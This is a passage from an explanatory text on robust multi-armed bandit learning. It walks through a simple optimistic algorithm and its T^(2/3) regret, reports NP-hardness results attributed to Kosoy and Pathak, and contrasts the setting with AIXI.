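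A simpler version of their algorithm shows how the learning works. The learner starts with a small set of average outcomes that it considers possible. It plays one option many times in a row, calculates the average outcome, and enlarges the set to include that average if it lies outside. It then plays the option with the best worst case according to the current set, or one for which the set contains no outcome. Because the set starts small, the learner is optimistic about options it hasn't tried, so it doesn't neglect a good option merely for lack of evidence. If the adversary never uses some harmful possibility, the learner never finds out about it, but that possibility also never harms the learner. The regret of this version grows as T^(2/3), where T is the number of rounds. Leaving out constants and logarithms, this is 10,000 after a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for the better algorithm.

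Kosoy and Pathak also report that several small generalisations of the problem are NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve them unless P = NP. Efficient learning is therefore possible here only for a family of incomplete models far narrower than the one R can learn with its oracle. A robust bandit is also a simpler problem than the one AIXI faces, because the options and the sets of distributions stay the same from round to round. The learner can safely try everything, since no choice does lasting damage.
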